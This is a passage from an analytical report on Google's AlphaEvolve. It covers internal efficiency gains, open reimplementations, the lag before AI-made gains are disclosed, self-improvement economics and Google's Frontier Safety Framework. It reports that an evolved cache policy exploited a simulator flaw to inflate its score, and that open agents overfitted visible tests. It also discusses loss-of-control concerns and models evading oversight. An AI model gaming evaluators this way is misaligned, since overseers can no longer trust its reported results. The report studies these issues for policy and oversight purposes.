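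Customer access to AlphaEvolve did not help anyone check Google's own figures. InfoQ explains that customers run it on their own code and score the results on their own machines. They therefore learn how well it works for them, but nothing about Borg.

### New internal uses in the May 2026 report

In its progress report, published between the two releases on 7 May 2026, Google DeepMind said AlphaEvolve had "graduated from pilot testing" to become a core component of Google's infrastructure and was a regular tool in TPU design. This is a stronger claim than any from 2025, because it implies continuing use of the agent itself. The report gives no details of the TPU work apart from Jeff Dean's remark about one circuit.

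According to the report, AlphaEvolve also reduced write amplification by 20% in Spanner, Google's distributed database. Write amplification is the total amount of data written to storage divided by the amount in the original request. Spanner writes new data to sorted files and later merges them into larger ones, a process called compaction, and each merge writes old data again. AlphaEvolve changed the rules for compaction. If 1 GB of updates had previously caused 10 GB of writing, it would now cause 8 GB. Merging less often is an easy way to reduce writes, but it leaves more files to search when the database reads. Google DeepMind doesn't report the effect on reads, so we can't tell whether AlphaEvolve found better rules or only reduced writes by making reads slower.

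### A cache policy in two days

A cache is a small, fast memory that keeps data close to the processor. When it is full, a replacement policy determines which data to remove. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve did work on such policies in two days that had previously taken people months. Its wording closely follows *ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of Google and the University of California, Berkeley, so it is almost certainly referring to that work.

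The team got this result by running ChampSim, a public processor simulator, on 11 public recordings of Google workloads. With AlphaEvolve's policy, the simulated processor completed 8.2% more instructions per clock cycle than with the standard policy, which removes whatever has gone unused the longest. The best earlier policy gained 2.9%, a gap of 5.3 percentage points. The gap was 3.1 points when the team switched off prefetching, which loads data before the processor requests it.

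The "months" are the researchers' estimate of how long a handmade policy would take. They made a more careful comparison on an older set of benchmarks by asking the creators of earlier policies how long their work had taken. AlphaEvolve needed 18 days on those benchmarks, which the researchers estimated was three to five times faster than people. That is probably a better guide to the time saved. The final test of the two-day policy used longer stretches of the same 11 workloads, so it doesn't show how the policy would perform on others.

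People still had to check AlphaEvolve's results. In an early run, it produced a policy that seemed to beat the best earlier one by 3–4%, but the policy exploited a flaw in ChampSim. When a policy kept a write out of the cache, the simulator lost the write, so the processor never spent time sending it to main memory. ChampSim had a check for this, but the compiler removed it when the team built the simulator to run fast. Gupta and colleagues also checked by hand that the final policies could be built in hardware.

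In August 2026, *ArchAgent v2* extended the system to prefetching and still described the cache policies as simulator models. The policies are promising designs, but they are not evidence of a gain in Google's data centers.

### "Nearly 9%" less storage

Google DeepMind also credits AlphaEvolve with insights for compiler strategies that reduced software's storage footprint by "nearly 9%". It cites no source, but the figure matches the 8.79% average reported in *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026), and the progress report thanks several of the same people.

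In that project AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for inlining, in which a compiler replaces a call to a function with a copy of the function's code. The copies usually make a program bigger. But if a function has only one caller, the compiler can delete both the call and the original, and the program shrinks. AlphaEvolve's rule aggressively inlines such functions.

The 8.79% reduction is an average over more than ten of Google's production programs, compared with the standard rule in LLVM, the open-source compiler project. Google was already using a neural network for this decision, and the network reduced size by 8.52%. A program that takes up 100 MB under the standard rule would take up 91.48 MB with the network and 91.21 MB with AlphaEvolve's rule. If this is the work behind the claim, switching from the network to the new rule would shrink Google's programs by only about 0.3%.

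The new rule could still be worth adopting. It is 143 lines of readable C++, compared with 2,115 for LLVM's own rule, and it remained effective on four monthly snapshots of a changing code base without retraining. Google had also chosen readable code over a neural network for Borg. Chen and colleagues caution that a rule that also had to make programs fast might be longer.

### Missing dates and unnamed chips

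Google DeepMind gives no deployment date for any of these results, so we can't calculate how long after deployment it disclosed them. There may be no lag for the cache and compiler work, because Google may not have deployed either when the papers came out in early 2026. The compiler study used code from around the summer of 2025, so it appeared within months of the experiments.

Google's announcements of new TPUs don't show when the circuit work reached production. When Google announced the TPU 8t and 8i in April 2026, it mentioned a partnership with Google DeepMind as a whole, not AlphaEvolve specifically. *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) added two more chips to the same generation on 9 November. Google's accounts of AlphaEvolve don't name the chip that contains its circuit, so it could be any of these four or none.

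### What outsiders could check

Google published the mathematical constructions that AlphaEvolve found, and anyone can check them without trusting the person or program that produced them. For example, AlphaEvolve raised the lower bound on the Ramsey number R(3,13) from 60 to 61, one of five such improvements that Znews' *Google gây sốc* describes. R(3,13) is the smallest number of points for which every network must contain either three points that are all linked to one another or thirteen with no links among them. The proof is a single network of 60 points that contains neither pattern, and a computer can confirm this from the list of links.

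The 0.7% is a different kind of claim. It compares how Google's machines behave under one rule with how they would have behaved under another, and only Google can observe the machines. Between these extremes are results that outsiders can partly test:

| Result | What Google published | What outsiders can test |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical constructions | The constructions | The whole claim |
| Encryption code for TPUs | Code for the largest speedup | Speed and correctness on a rented TPU |
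| Inlining rule | The rule and its baseline | The effect on public programs, but not on Google's |
| Borg scheduling rule | The formula | Its behavior on old workload data, but not the 0.7% |
| Gemini training kernel | A description and two percentages | Neither percentage |
| Spanner compaction | One percentage | Nothing |

The encryption work is the best example of an infrastructure gain that outsiders can examine. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* describes a 24-hour search on 100 TPU v5e chips that reduced the time for a basic operation on encrypted data from 10 to 4 milliseconds. The paper links to the code for each of three successive changes, the largest of which removed an unnecessary conversion between number formats. This is enough detail for readers to catch mistakes. For one part of the operation, the paper reports a speedup of 2.85 times,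 but the times it lists, 9.4 and 3.5 milliseconds, give a speedup of about 2.7. The error is trivial, but people outside Google could not check the 0.7% figure closely enough to find a similar one.

Customers' results also provide evidence. The payments company Klarna, for example, doubled the training speed of one of its models after AlphaEvolve explored about 6,000 programs in three weeks. Klarna presumably knows how fast its own model trains, so this is reasonable evidence that AlphaEvolve can work outside Google. But InfoQ points out that all the figures released with general availability came from Google or from testimonials on its blog, with no independent benchmarks. Google is also unlikely to have published testimonials from customers who did not benefit.

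### Open reimplementations

Programmers outside Google built their own systems without waiting for access to AlphaEvolve. Asankhaya Sharma released OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, in 2025. ShinkaEvolve followed in September and CodeEvolve in October.

Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *CODEEVOLVE*, compared their system with AlphaEvolve's published results on nine mathematical problems. It did better on four, tied on one and did worse on four. The wins and losses were of very different sizes:

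| Problem | AlphaEvolve | CodeEvolve's best | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 circles in a square (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 0.005% better |
| 32 circles in a square (higher is better) | 2.93794 | 2.93956 | 0.06% better |
| 21 circles in a rectangle (higher is better) | 2.36583 | 2.36583 | Tie |
| Spacing 16 points in a plane (lower is better) | 12.88927 | 12.88923 | 0.0003% better |
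| Spacing 14 points in space (lower is better) | 4.16585 | 4.16579 | 0.001% better |
| 11 hexagons in a hexagon (lower is better) | 3.93009 | 3.93794 | 0.2% worse |
| 12 hexagons in a hexagon (lower is better) | 3.94191 | 4.00001 | 1.5% worse |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50316 | 1.51343 | 0.7% worse |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.96102 | 0.88110 | 8.3% worse |

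CodeEvolve's small wins still count, because even a tiny improvement can be a new record in mathematics. But it lost by much wider margins than it won, so "matches or surpasses on 5 of 9" makes the two systems sound more equal than they are. AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown. CodeEvolve beat it on the 26-circle problem for about $6 with a small open model, which suggests that at least some of these results don't require Google's resources.

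With that same small model, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve didn't reach AlphaEvolve's published value on any of the nine problems in three runs each. A stronger model might have brought them closer.

The CodeEvolve team also tried online bin packing, the problem closest to Borg's. For bins with a capacity of 500, its best rule came within 0.2% of the theoretical minimum number of bins, beating EoH, an earlier open system. At a capacity of 100, it used 3–4% more bins than the minimum, and EoH did clearly better. So outsiders can evolve packing rules roughly like the one Google put into production, though a rule that works well on one version of the problem may do badly on another.

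### What these agents change in the code

Open systems also let researchers study how the search works. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., May 2026) analyzed 121 runs of four open frameworks, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. The runs covered six mathematical tasks and ten programming-contest problems, used five language models, and lasted 100 rounds each.

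The researchers used a language model to sort every edit into one or more of nine types, and checked a sample of 200 against a person's labels. The most common type was adjusting a number already in the program. The edits most likely to raise the score were rarer ones, such as calling an outside library, making the code more efficient or changing its structure. The agents also wasted effort, since in a typical run about 30% of the lines they added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier.

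To find out how much of the progress came from adjusting numbers, the team took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and used a standard optimization method to try 24 settings of the numbers in each, leaving the program's structure unchanged. Of the 15 programs compared with the final result of their run, 13 matched or beat it after this tuning. On these tasks, the later rounds of evolution seem to have been an inefficient way to tune numbers.

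Google's compiler team had already divided the work in a similar way. In *Magellan*, AlphaEvolve writes the logic and a separate optimizer sets the numbers. Chen and colleagues found this much more efficient than leaving both to the language model. The published formula for the Borg rule, by contrast, has no tuned constants, so any gains must come from its structure.

Pelleriti and colleagues also rescored some of the contest programs on hidden tests. Two of the four frameworks overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, meaning the programs improved on the visible tests but not on the hidden ones. The study did not include AlphaEvolve, whose results could differ, but the finding supports Google's decision to test the scheduling rule on workloads the search hadn't seen. It is also a reason to test the cache policies the same way.

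### How much of a head start the silence gave

Once Google had described its method, outsiders needed at most about four months to build the first working systems. If Google had published the method when the scheduling rule went live, they might have had such systems 12 to 17 months earlier, the length of the disclosure lag. That is a rough upper estimate of the head start Google gained by not disclosing the method. The models of 2024 were weaker, so early copies might have achieved less. Google had also published FunSearch by then, and the EoH team was already building on the idea in 2024. Outsiders mainly lacked the knowledge that the basic method worked on a production system.

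The reimplementations don't show that a competitor could have reproduced the 0.7%, because they were all tested on problems where anyone can write the evaluator in a few lines of code. To reproduce the Borg result, a competitor would also need Google's simulator and job records. Another large cloud company could build a similar simulator from its own records and run an open agent against it. If one has done so, it could have recovered a comparable share of its capacity, but we can't judge how likely that is from the benchmarks above.

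## What the delay does and does not show about unreported gains

If Google could use an AI-made scheduling rule for a year before announcing it, other developers may be using improvements that nobody outside has heard of. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. A developer had a working self-applied gain.
2. Outsiders did not know about it for a year.
3. Nothing required or prompted the developer to disclose it.
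4. Other such gains may therefore be unreported now.
5. Outside estimates of AI progress may therefore run late.

The first two steps are well supported. Only Google could measure the rule's effect, but it would have had little reason to run the rule across its whole fleet if the rule wasted capacity. The third step needs a qualification. Leaving aside whether any law applied, Google did disclose the rule in May 2025, for reasons we don't know. The case shows that a developer can wait a year to disclose a gain, but not that Google would have withheld this one indefinitely.

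The fourth step is only that other gains "may" be unreported, which is hard to deny. The best evidence for a stronger claim comes from the spring of 2024, when a count of public cases would have missed the scheduling rule and, very probably, ECO. So at least two gains were probably unreported at one company at that time. We can't work out a similar minimum for today until developers disclose what they are using now.

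### Why the known lags mislead

Outsiders can measure a disclosure lag only after the developer discloses the gain. In an invented example, ten AI-made improvements enter production on the same day, and an outsider checks the public record three years later.

| Gain | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months until disclosure | 2 | 4 | 9 | 13 | 17 | 40 | 60 | Never | Never | Never |
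| Known after 36 months? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |

The outsider sees gains A to E, with an average lag of 9 months and a maximum of 17. Half of the gains are still secret, so these lags don't show that developers disclose everything within a year and a half. By the end of the fifth year, F and G have come out and the average has risen to about 21 months, although no developer has become more secretive. The average never includes H, I and J because they are never disclosed.

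Medical researchers have a similar problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends. They record that each of these patients survived at least until the trial ended, which keeps them from underestimating survival. They can do this because they know how many patients enrolled. Outsiders don't know how many AI-made improvements a company has in production, so they can't make the same correction.

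The comparison of Google's own systems includes only disclosed improvements, so it can omit longer lags. The longest lag in it is about 17 months. If Google began using another AI-made improvement in early 2024 and still hasn't disclosed it in October 2026, that lag is already more than two and a half years, but the comparison can't include it. The bias is stronger for recent cases. An improvement that entered production six months ago can be in the record only if its developer announced it within six months, so recent lags look short however long developers usually wait.

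METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, points out that reports of AI contributions to optimization problems, including AlphaEvolve's, are biased toward successes. In May 2025 Google described four uses of AlphaEvolve on its own infrastructure, all of them successful, but outsiders can't tell how many problems Google had tried it on in total. The public record may therefore leave out some gains while also making success look more common than it is.

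We also can't tell from the lags which gains stay unreported. Developers may not bother to announce small ones, in which case outsiders are missing little. Or they may hold back the largest, because those would help a competitor most.

### Why Google may have waited

Knowing why Google delayed the announcement would help us judge what else it might withhold. Google DeepMind gives no reason in the announcement, the white paper or the May 2026 progress report, and no other public explanation is known. We can therefore only draw inferences from Google's behavior.

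Trade secrecy is the obvious explanation for the delay, since a company that fits more jobs onto its machines has lower costs until its rivals learn to do the same. Google has not published the size of its fleet or the tiling heuristic for the Gemini kernel. But it published the scheduling formula in full, so protecting the formula probably wasn't the reason for the delay. Google may instead have been protecting AlphaEvolve itself, because a rival could learn more from hearing that evolved code works in production than from seven lines of code suited to Google's workloads.

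The evidence of sensitivity is clearer at another company. METR's *Q* (2026), a study of whether AI has sped up discovery, quotes Anthropic's statement that it limits how much its Claude Fable 5 model helps develop frontier language models. Anthropic first applied the limit without telling users and later made it visible. It may have set the limit for safety as much as for competition, and the case is not evidence of Google's motives in 2024.

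Google may also have wanted a full year of measurements to cover seasonal changes in the mix of jobs. The ECO team may have waited for the same reason. However, Google announced its cooling system after a few months, and it could have announced the scheduling rule with a preliminary figure.

Publication review is a less convincing explanation for the delay. Unlike the AlphaDev team, the AlphaEvolve team didn't have to wait for a journal, because Google released the white paper itself. Google's internal review did block a paper critical of AlphaChip, but there is no sign that it delayed AlphaEvolve.

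The white paper's contents suggest a more ordinary reason for the delay, which is that Google waited to include later results. Google DeepMind reports work on more than 50 open mathematical problems and improvements to 14 matrix multiplication algorithms. The team used Gemini 2.0, which very probably came after the scheduling rule, so the team could not have written this paper in May 2024. It could have written a shorter one about scheduling, so this reason explains the delay only if Google preferred to make one large announcement.

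Product timing explains little of the delay, because Google had nothing to sell until months after the announcement. Long chip design cycles explain even less, because the scheduling rule needed no new hardware and Google announced the TPU circuit change while the chip was still being designed.

Companies have a motive to report AI-made gains as well, since the gains are good advertising for the AI. METR quotes OpenAI's launch post for GPT-5.6, in which OpenAI says the model launched and monitored a training process that made text generation more than 15% more efficient. Researchers also want credit for their work.

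On this evidence, Google seems most likely to have delayed the announcement because it wanted a full paper and a solid production record. The main reason to think so is that it eventually published the formula. This explanation would be only partly reassuring, because if Google discloses gains when they make a good paper, it may never disclose useful ones that don't. If Google delayed to keep its gains secret, it would keep the most valuable ones hidden longest.

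### How much progress a 1% saving represents

A long silence can conceal a small amount of progress. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect estimates of how quickly AI training becomes more efficient. One widely used estimate is that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If $s$ is the fraction of computing saved and $t$ is the time in years that ordinary progress takes to save as much, then

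$$3^{-t} = 1 - s, \qquad t = \frac{\ln\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)}{\ln 3}$$

For a saving of 1%, $t$ is about 0.009 years, or 3.3 days. The 1% cut in Gemini's training time was therefore worth about three days of progress at the usual pace. The faster the usual pace, the fewer days a given saving is worth:

| Yearly gain in training efficiency | What the estimate covers | Days of progress in a 1% saving |
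|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Pretraining, at the largest scale | 4.0 |
| 3 times | Pretraining | 3.3 |
| 3.5 times | All stages of training | 2.9 |
| 6 times | Illustration only | 2.0 |
| 10 times | All stages of training | 1.6 |

Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, is the first and usually the largest stage of training. Cunningham and colleagues do not list the sixfold rate among their estimates, but it falls within their range. Because Google's 1% is rounded, the saving was worth between 1.7 and 5 days at the threefold rate.

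The conversion is imprecise because estimates of efficiency usually count the calculations needed to train a model, whereas AlphaEvolve's kernel performs the same calculations in less time. Google benefits in much the same way, since it needs its chips for fewer hours, but an estimate based on counting calculations would not include this saving.

We can't convert the scheduling rule's 0.7% in this way, because it measures capacity recovered across all of Google's computing, which also runs services such as search and video. Much of that capacity may be on ordinary servers that are of little use for training Gemini on TPUs. Even if Google could use all of it for training, it would have slightly more computing, but each model would still need as much as before. The 0.7% may well be worth more money than the 1%, since it applies to the whole fleet, but it doesn't measure AI progress.

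### When small gains would add up

Ten hidden savings the size of the kernel's would equal 33 days of progress at the threefold rate. If the five undisclosed gains in the invented example had each cut training time by 1%, outsiders would be unaware of about 17 days of progress after three years. A company would need about 11 extra savings of 1% every year to make its progress 10% faster, and 109 a year to achieve the whole threefold improvement this way.

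Outsiders could not detect a single saving of this size by testing the finished model. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a 1% gain in training efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of ability that the research organization Epoch AI compiles from many tests. About 15 such gains would add one point, the difference between Anthropic's successive models Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

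Whether outside estimates lag, as the fifth step claims, depends on what they measure. Researchers usually infer algorithmic progress from released models by estimating how much of the models' improvement isn't explained by growth in computing. If an unreported saving in computing helped improve a released model, the model's score already reflects it, even though nobody outside the company knows where the improvement came from. But the method requires a good figure for the computing used in training, and Cunningham and colleagues call the figures for models since 2024 uncertain.

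Outsiders also can't test a model that a developer is using internally but hasn't released, so they learn about its abilities late. They are late to learn how much AI contributed to an improvement, too, and AlphaEvolve's year of internal use is an example of this second delay. In 2024, an outsider could have measured Gemini's abilities accurately without knowing that a language model was finding improvements for Google's data centers.

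Public records provide a partial check on how much AI might be contributing in private. METR compiled histories of seven long-running optimization problems, including a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible and the playing strength of the chess program Stockfish. Progress did not clearly accelerate on any of them. In the training contest, AI was credited with five contributions, which accounted for a fairly small share of total progress.

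AI's effect is easier to see in computer security. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 39 vulnerabilities from January to early August 2026, compared with six in all of 2025. METR could confirm that AI had found 18 of them.

METR suggests that the contrast may exist because people spent more on searching for vulnerabilities, because optimization is harder for language models, or because the data is poor. AI companies may also be keeping discoveries secret, which METR considers quite plausible for algorithmic efficiency. The public record is still moderate evidence against a large hidden acceleration, because anyone can enter these contests with a public model. It is weaker evidence about what a company can do with an unreleased model, private test data and far more computing power.

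### What compounding would require

A hundred separate savings can add up to a large gain without compounding. For gains to compound, each one has to make later ones easier to find. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes this process with three quantities:

- how much a stronger AI raises the productivity of later research;
- how much harder further improvement becomes as ability advances;
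- how long an improvement takes to return as greater research ability.

An invented example shows how the delay interacts with the relative size of successive gains. Suppose a 1% gain leads to a 0.5% gain, then a 0.25% gain, and so on. The total approaches 2%. If each gain is instead 1.1 times as large as the last, the gains keep growing, and the delay determines how fast. They double in a little over seven rounds, which is about three and a half years if a round takes six months, or about seven months if a round takes one month.

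AlphaEvolve's developers said in 2025 that their feedback loops took months. That time is unrelated to the disclosure lag, because Google could use an improvement to train its next model as soon as the improvement worked, even if no one outside the company knew about it.

The kernel probably had a tiny effect on later discoveries. Cheaper training would make Gemini better at writing kernels only if Google spent the saving on more training, and by the estimate above, 1% more training would raise Gemini's score by 0.065 points.

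Gains of this kind are also limited. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel that runs at half of a chip's maximum efficiency, which can at most double in speed. They also consider what happens when AI improves only some of the steps in training. If training has two parts that each account for half the cost, making one part ten times as efficient reduces the total to 55% of the original, and further improvements to that part can't bring it below 50%. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt", and expect AI to help most with tasks where checking a result takes few resources. Timing a kernel is one such task, whereas finding out whether a new model architecture is better can require a large training run.

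### Hidden acceleration or ordinary engineering

In April 2025, the month before Google announced AlphaEvolve, the AI safety organization Apollo Research published *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report on secret internal use of AI. It warned that a company might use a misaligned AI system (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) in its own AI research and lose control of it, and that a small group might gain great power without anyone outside noticing. AlphaEvolve supports the premise that outsiders can miss important internal uses of AI, but it is not an example of either danger. Engineers could read all seven lines of the scheduling rule, and Gemini had no part in running Borg.

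*AI 2027*, a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues from the same month, describes AI systems speeding up AI research until they become superintelligent. A critical essay, *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, lists the speedups the forecast assumes: 1.03 to 1.3 times with the AI tools of the day, 5 times with a superhuman coder, and 250 times with a superintelligent AI researcher.

The forecasters are not known to have commented on AlphaEvolve, but we can compare their figures with Google's. If progress is threefold each year, a speedup of 1.03 adds about 11 days of progress a year, which equals just over three savings of 1%. A speedup of 1.3 equals 33 such savings, and Google disclosed one. AI also helps researchers in other ways, such as writing code, so the whole speedup doesn't have to come from savings like the kernel's. Google's result is therefore compatible with the bottom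 of the forecasters' range but gives little support to the top.

The delay gives even less support to the later speedups, on which *AI 2027*'s early dates depend. According to the essay, the forecast's own estimates imply a median wait of well over a century for superintelligence with neither AI tools nor more computing power. Under Amdahl's law, named in the essay's title, the parts of a job that don't get faster limit how fast the whole can become. If half of AI research continued at human speed, even an infinitely fast AI could only double the overall pace. *State of play of AI progress*, another response to the forecast, accepts that an explosion is the natural conclusion when extrapolating from conditions inside AI labs. It calls the forecast well thought out but dependent on a few key assumptions.

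Two days after the announcement, Romero (2025), in *How Google Created an AI That Improves Itself*, called AlphaEvolve "the dawn of recursive AI" but described its numbers as only "ok". He also thought it was "no wonder" that Google's models had improved so much lately, linking this to AlphaEvolve. The published results don't support that link, since a saving worth about three days of progress can't explain much of the improvement.

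For the results disclosed in May 2025, the episode seems to have been ordinary engineering. Engineers have tuned schedulers and kernels by hand for decades, and companies don't announce every improvement. Nobody treated those unannounced improvements as concealed progress in AI, and gains of 0.7% and 1% are not unusual for this kind of work. The best objection is that more hand-made gains generally require more engineers, whereas AI-made gains could become more frequent as the models improve, without new hires. Whether the ordinary-engineering view remains right depends on how much each better model adds to research.

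### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues try to answer that question for the AI industry as a whole. (Tom Cunningham, the lead author, also co-wrote METR's study of discovery rates.) They define self-sustaining acceleration as progress in AI that keeps getting faster without any growth in outside inputs, such as staff or training computing. In simplified notation, their condition is

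$$r \times e \times k > 1$$

Here $r$ is the percentage growth in training efficiency from 1% growth in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because efficiency and research inputs have both been roughly tripling each year. The term $k$, about 6.5, is the number of ECI points gained per unit increase in the natural logarithm of efficiency, and $e$ is the proportional increase in research effort from a model that scores one point higher. The loop sustains itself if $e$ is greater than $1/6.5$, or about 15%.

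Nobody has measured $e$ directly, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold increase is about 9% per point, well below 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give only 2–4% per point.

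The result is sensitive to how fast efficiency grows. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency across all stages of training improves tenfold a year. If research inputs only triple, $r$ becomes $\ln 10/\ln 3$, or 2.1, and the threshold falls to about 7%. The 9% estimate would then exceed the threshold, but the estimates from METR's survey would still be below it.

Research inputs may also have grown faster recently, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The best reading of the evidence is that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but the evidence is thin, and Cunningham and colleagues call the calibration very rough.

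A loop below the threshold can still speed up AI progress, as long as companies keep adding people and chips. Cunningham and colleagues believe the loop is getting stronger and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their result is consistent with hidden gains that are large in total, but makes it less likely that such gains already sustain an acceleration by themselves.

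Better estimates would require figures that only AI companies have. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much companies spend on running AI for research. They ask companies to publish that spending, along with the growth in training efficiency and the share of technical advances that AI produced. A company could report these figures without revealing any particular algorithm. If Google had published that share for its infrastructure in 2024, outsiders might have learned that AI was already improving its data centers.

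## Which reporting rules would have reached AlphaEvolve

Suppose Google built AlphaEvolve around an existing Gemini model today, and in a year of internal use the agent found the same improved scheduling rule and faster kernel for training Gemini. Most of the rules that now apply to Google would not require it to tell anyone outside the company. The main exception is the European Union's code of practice, under which Google would probably have to describe the training work to a regulator in confidence.

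### Google's own policy during the year of use

Google DeepMind first published its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024, at least three days after the scheduling rule entered production. The framework is the company's policy on severe risks from its most advanced models. It sets "critical capability levels", which are abilities that could make a model dangerous unless Google adds protections.

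Two of these levels concerned AI that does AI research. A model reached the first if its wide use could greatly speed up research at a leading laboratory, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress, and the second if it could fully automate AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labor.

AlphaEvolve was far below either level. If training efficiency normally triples each year, tripling that pace would take about 219 extra savings of 1% every year, and Google disclosed only one such saving. Even reaching a level would not have obliged Google to tell anyone, because Google DeepMind was still "exploring internal policies" on alerting outside bodies. It also didn't expect to have the framework fully working until early 2025.

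Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) came out on 4 February 2025 and was current when Google announced AlphaEvolve. It lowered the example for the first level from three to two times the pace of progress in 2020–2024, which was still far beyond AlphaEvolve's gains. It also required an internal review of the safety case (a written argument that the risks are acceptably low) for any model that had reached a critical level. But Google had to complete the review only before offering the model to the general public, so a tool for staff would not have needed one.

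Version 2.0 also added a disclosure clause, which later versions keep almost word for word. Google aims to share relevant information with governments if a model both reaches a critical level and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". The clause would not apply if a Gemini model doubled the pace of AI progress but Google judged its protections adequate.

This fits poorly with Google DeepMind's own concern that faster AI research might call for further measures so that "social institutions continue to be able to adapt". Institutions can't adapt to an acceleration they don't know about, even if the company has secured the model behind it well.

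### The versions of September 2025 and April 2026

Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 22 September 2025. A model now reaches the acceleration level if Google or someone else has used it to speed up AI development, with "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google DeepMind removed the numerical example and the fixed period for comparison. It also removed the word "can", so a model that could speed up research but hasn't yet done so no longer qualifies.

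Google does not define "historical rates", and the choice of period could matter a good deal. If five successive models each raised the pace of progress by 15%, together they would double it, since $1.15^5 \approx 2.01$. The fifth model would reach the old example of a twofold acceleration if the baseline were 2020–2024. But if the baseline were the pace just before each model arrived, every model would show only a 15% increase, and perhaps none of them would count as substantial.

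The automation level now applies to a model that can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same total cost. Version 3.0 was the first to make Google's own use of a model depend on a review. It called for one before "large scale internal deployment" of a model at either level, but didn't define "large scale".

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 April 2026, replaced "large scale" with "high-risk". It defines high-risk internal deployments as uses by employees "with the potential to enable severe threat scenarios", and gives automating machine-learning research as an example. The new wording suits AlphaEvolve better, since an agent can matter a great deal to AI research while using little computing power. Tuning a kernel for Gemini's training automates a small piece of that research, so Google could plausibly classify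 this use as high-risk. Google could also argue that a faster kernel enables no severe threat.

The same version added a lower "tracked" level for models that can understand their own situation and get around basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out a serious loss of control. Google also has to review high-risk internal uses of these models. A future AlphaEvolve might therefore need a review well before any model doubled the pace of research, but the review would stay inside Google.

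| Version | Level for speeding up AI research | Review of internal use | Who outside Google would hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | Could speed it up, e.g. threefold | No set review; some monitoring suggested | No one; policy still under study |
| 2.0, February 2025 | Can or did speed it up, e.g. to twice the 2020–2024 rate | None before internal use | Governments, if the risk is unmitigated and material |
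| 3.0, September 2025 | Did speed it up "substantially" | Before large-scale use, at a critical level | Same |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Same as 3.0 | Before high-risk use, at a critical or tracked level | Same |

Google has also changed when it tests its models. In 2024 it aimed to test them after every sixfold increase in effective compute (a combined measure of computing, data and algorithms) and every three months of fine-tuning, whether or not it was about to release them. Under version 3.1, the main assessment is due before a new model's first release outside Google. Google says it also runs some checks on earlier versions, but staff could use a powerful model for months before its main assessment.

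An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the tracked levels but calls the new governance section thin. It objects that the framework still depends on Google's own judgment, with limited outside accountability. This is the main weakness for AlphaEvolve. Better definitions would improve Google's internal decisions, but they would not have shortened the disclosure lag.

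### What Google's model reports say about the research levels

Google publishes some of its test results when it releases a model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes four main dangers from AI that does AI research:

- malicious groups could build dangerous AI more easily;
- developers could come to rely on an untrustworthy AI that quietly sabotages their work;
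- one country or company could gain a destabilizing lead;
- progress could outrun the people and institutions that oversee it.

The report found Gemini 3 Pro "substantially below the alert threshold", which Google sets below the critical level as an early warning. The main test was RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks on which a score of 1 matches a human expert's reference solution.

Three months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the model card for the next version, reported an average score of 1.27, up from 1.04. One task resembles AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini's training kernel, since the model must make a training script run faster without changing what the script does. Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the time from 300 seconds to 47, while the human reference solution took 94.

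The model therefore beat the human reference on average and halved its running time on one task, but was still below the alert threshold. These results may be consistent, because RE-Bench tasks are short and have clear scores, unlike most AI research. But the card doesn't give the threshold's value, so readers can't tell whether 1.27 is close to it.

The card also doesn't mention AlphaEvolve or any other use of the model inside Google. Its list of distribution channels covers products and services for customers. If Google had published a card like this in 2024, readers would have learned how well a Gemini model did on research tasks, but not that a Gemini-based agent was already improving data centers. Google has released several newer models since February 2026, including Gemini 4 Argon, so the result is weak evidence about the models its engineers use now.

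Even this limited reporting has depended on Google keeping its promises. Fortune (2025) reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, which critics called a breach of commitments it had made to the US government and at an international summit. Google announced AlphaEvolve seven weeks after that release.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. As enacted, it covers companies that train a general-purpose model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Google almost certainly meets both thresholds.

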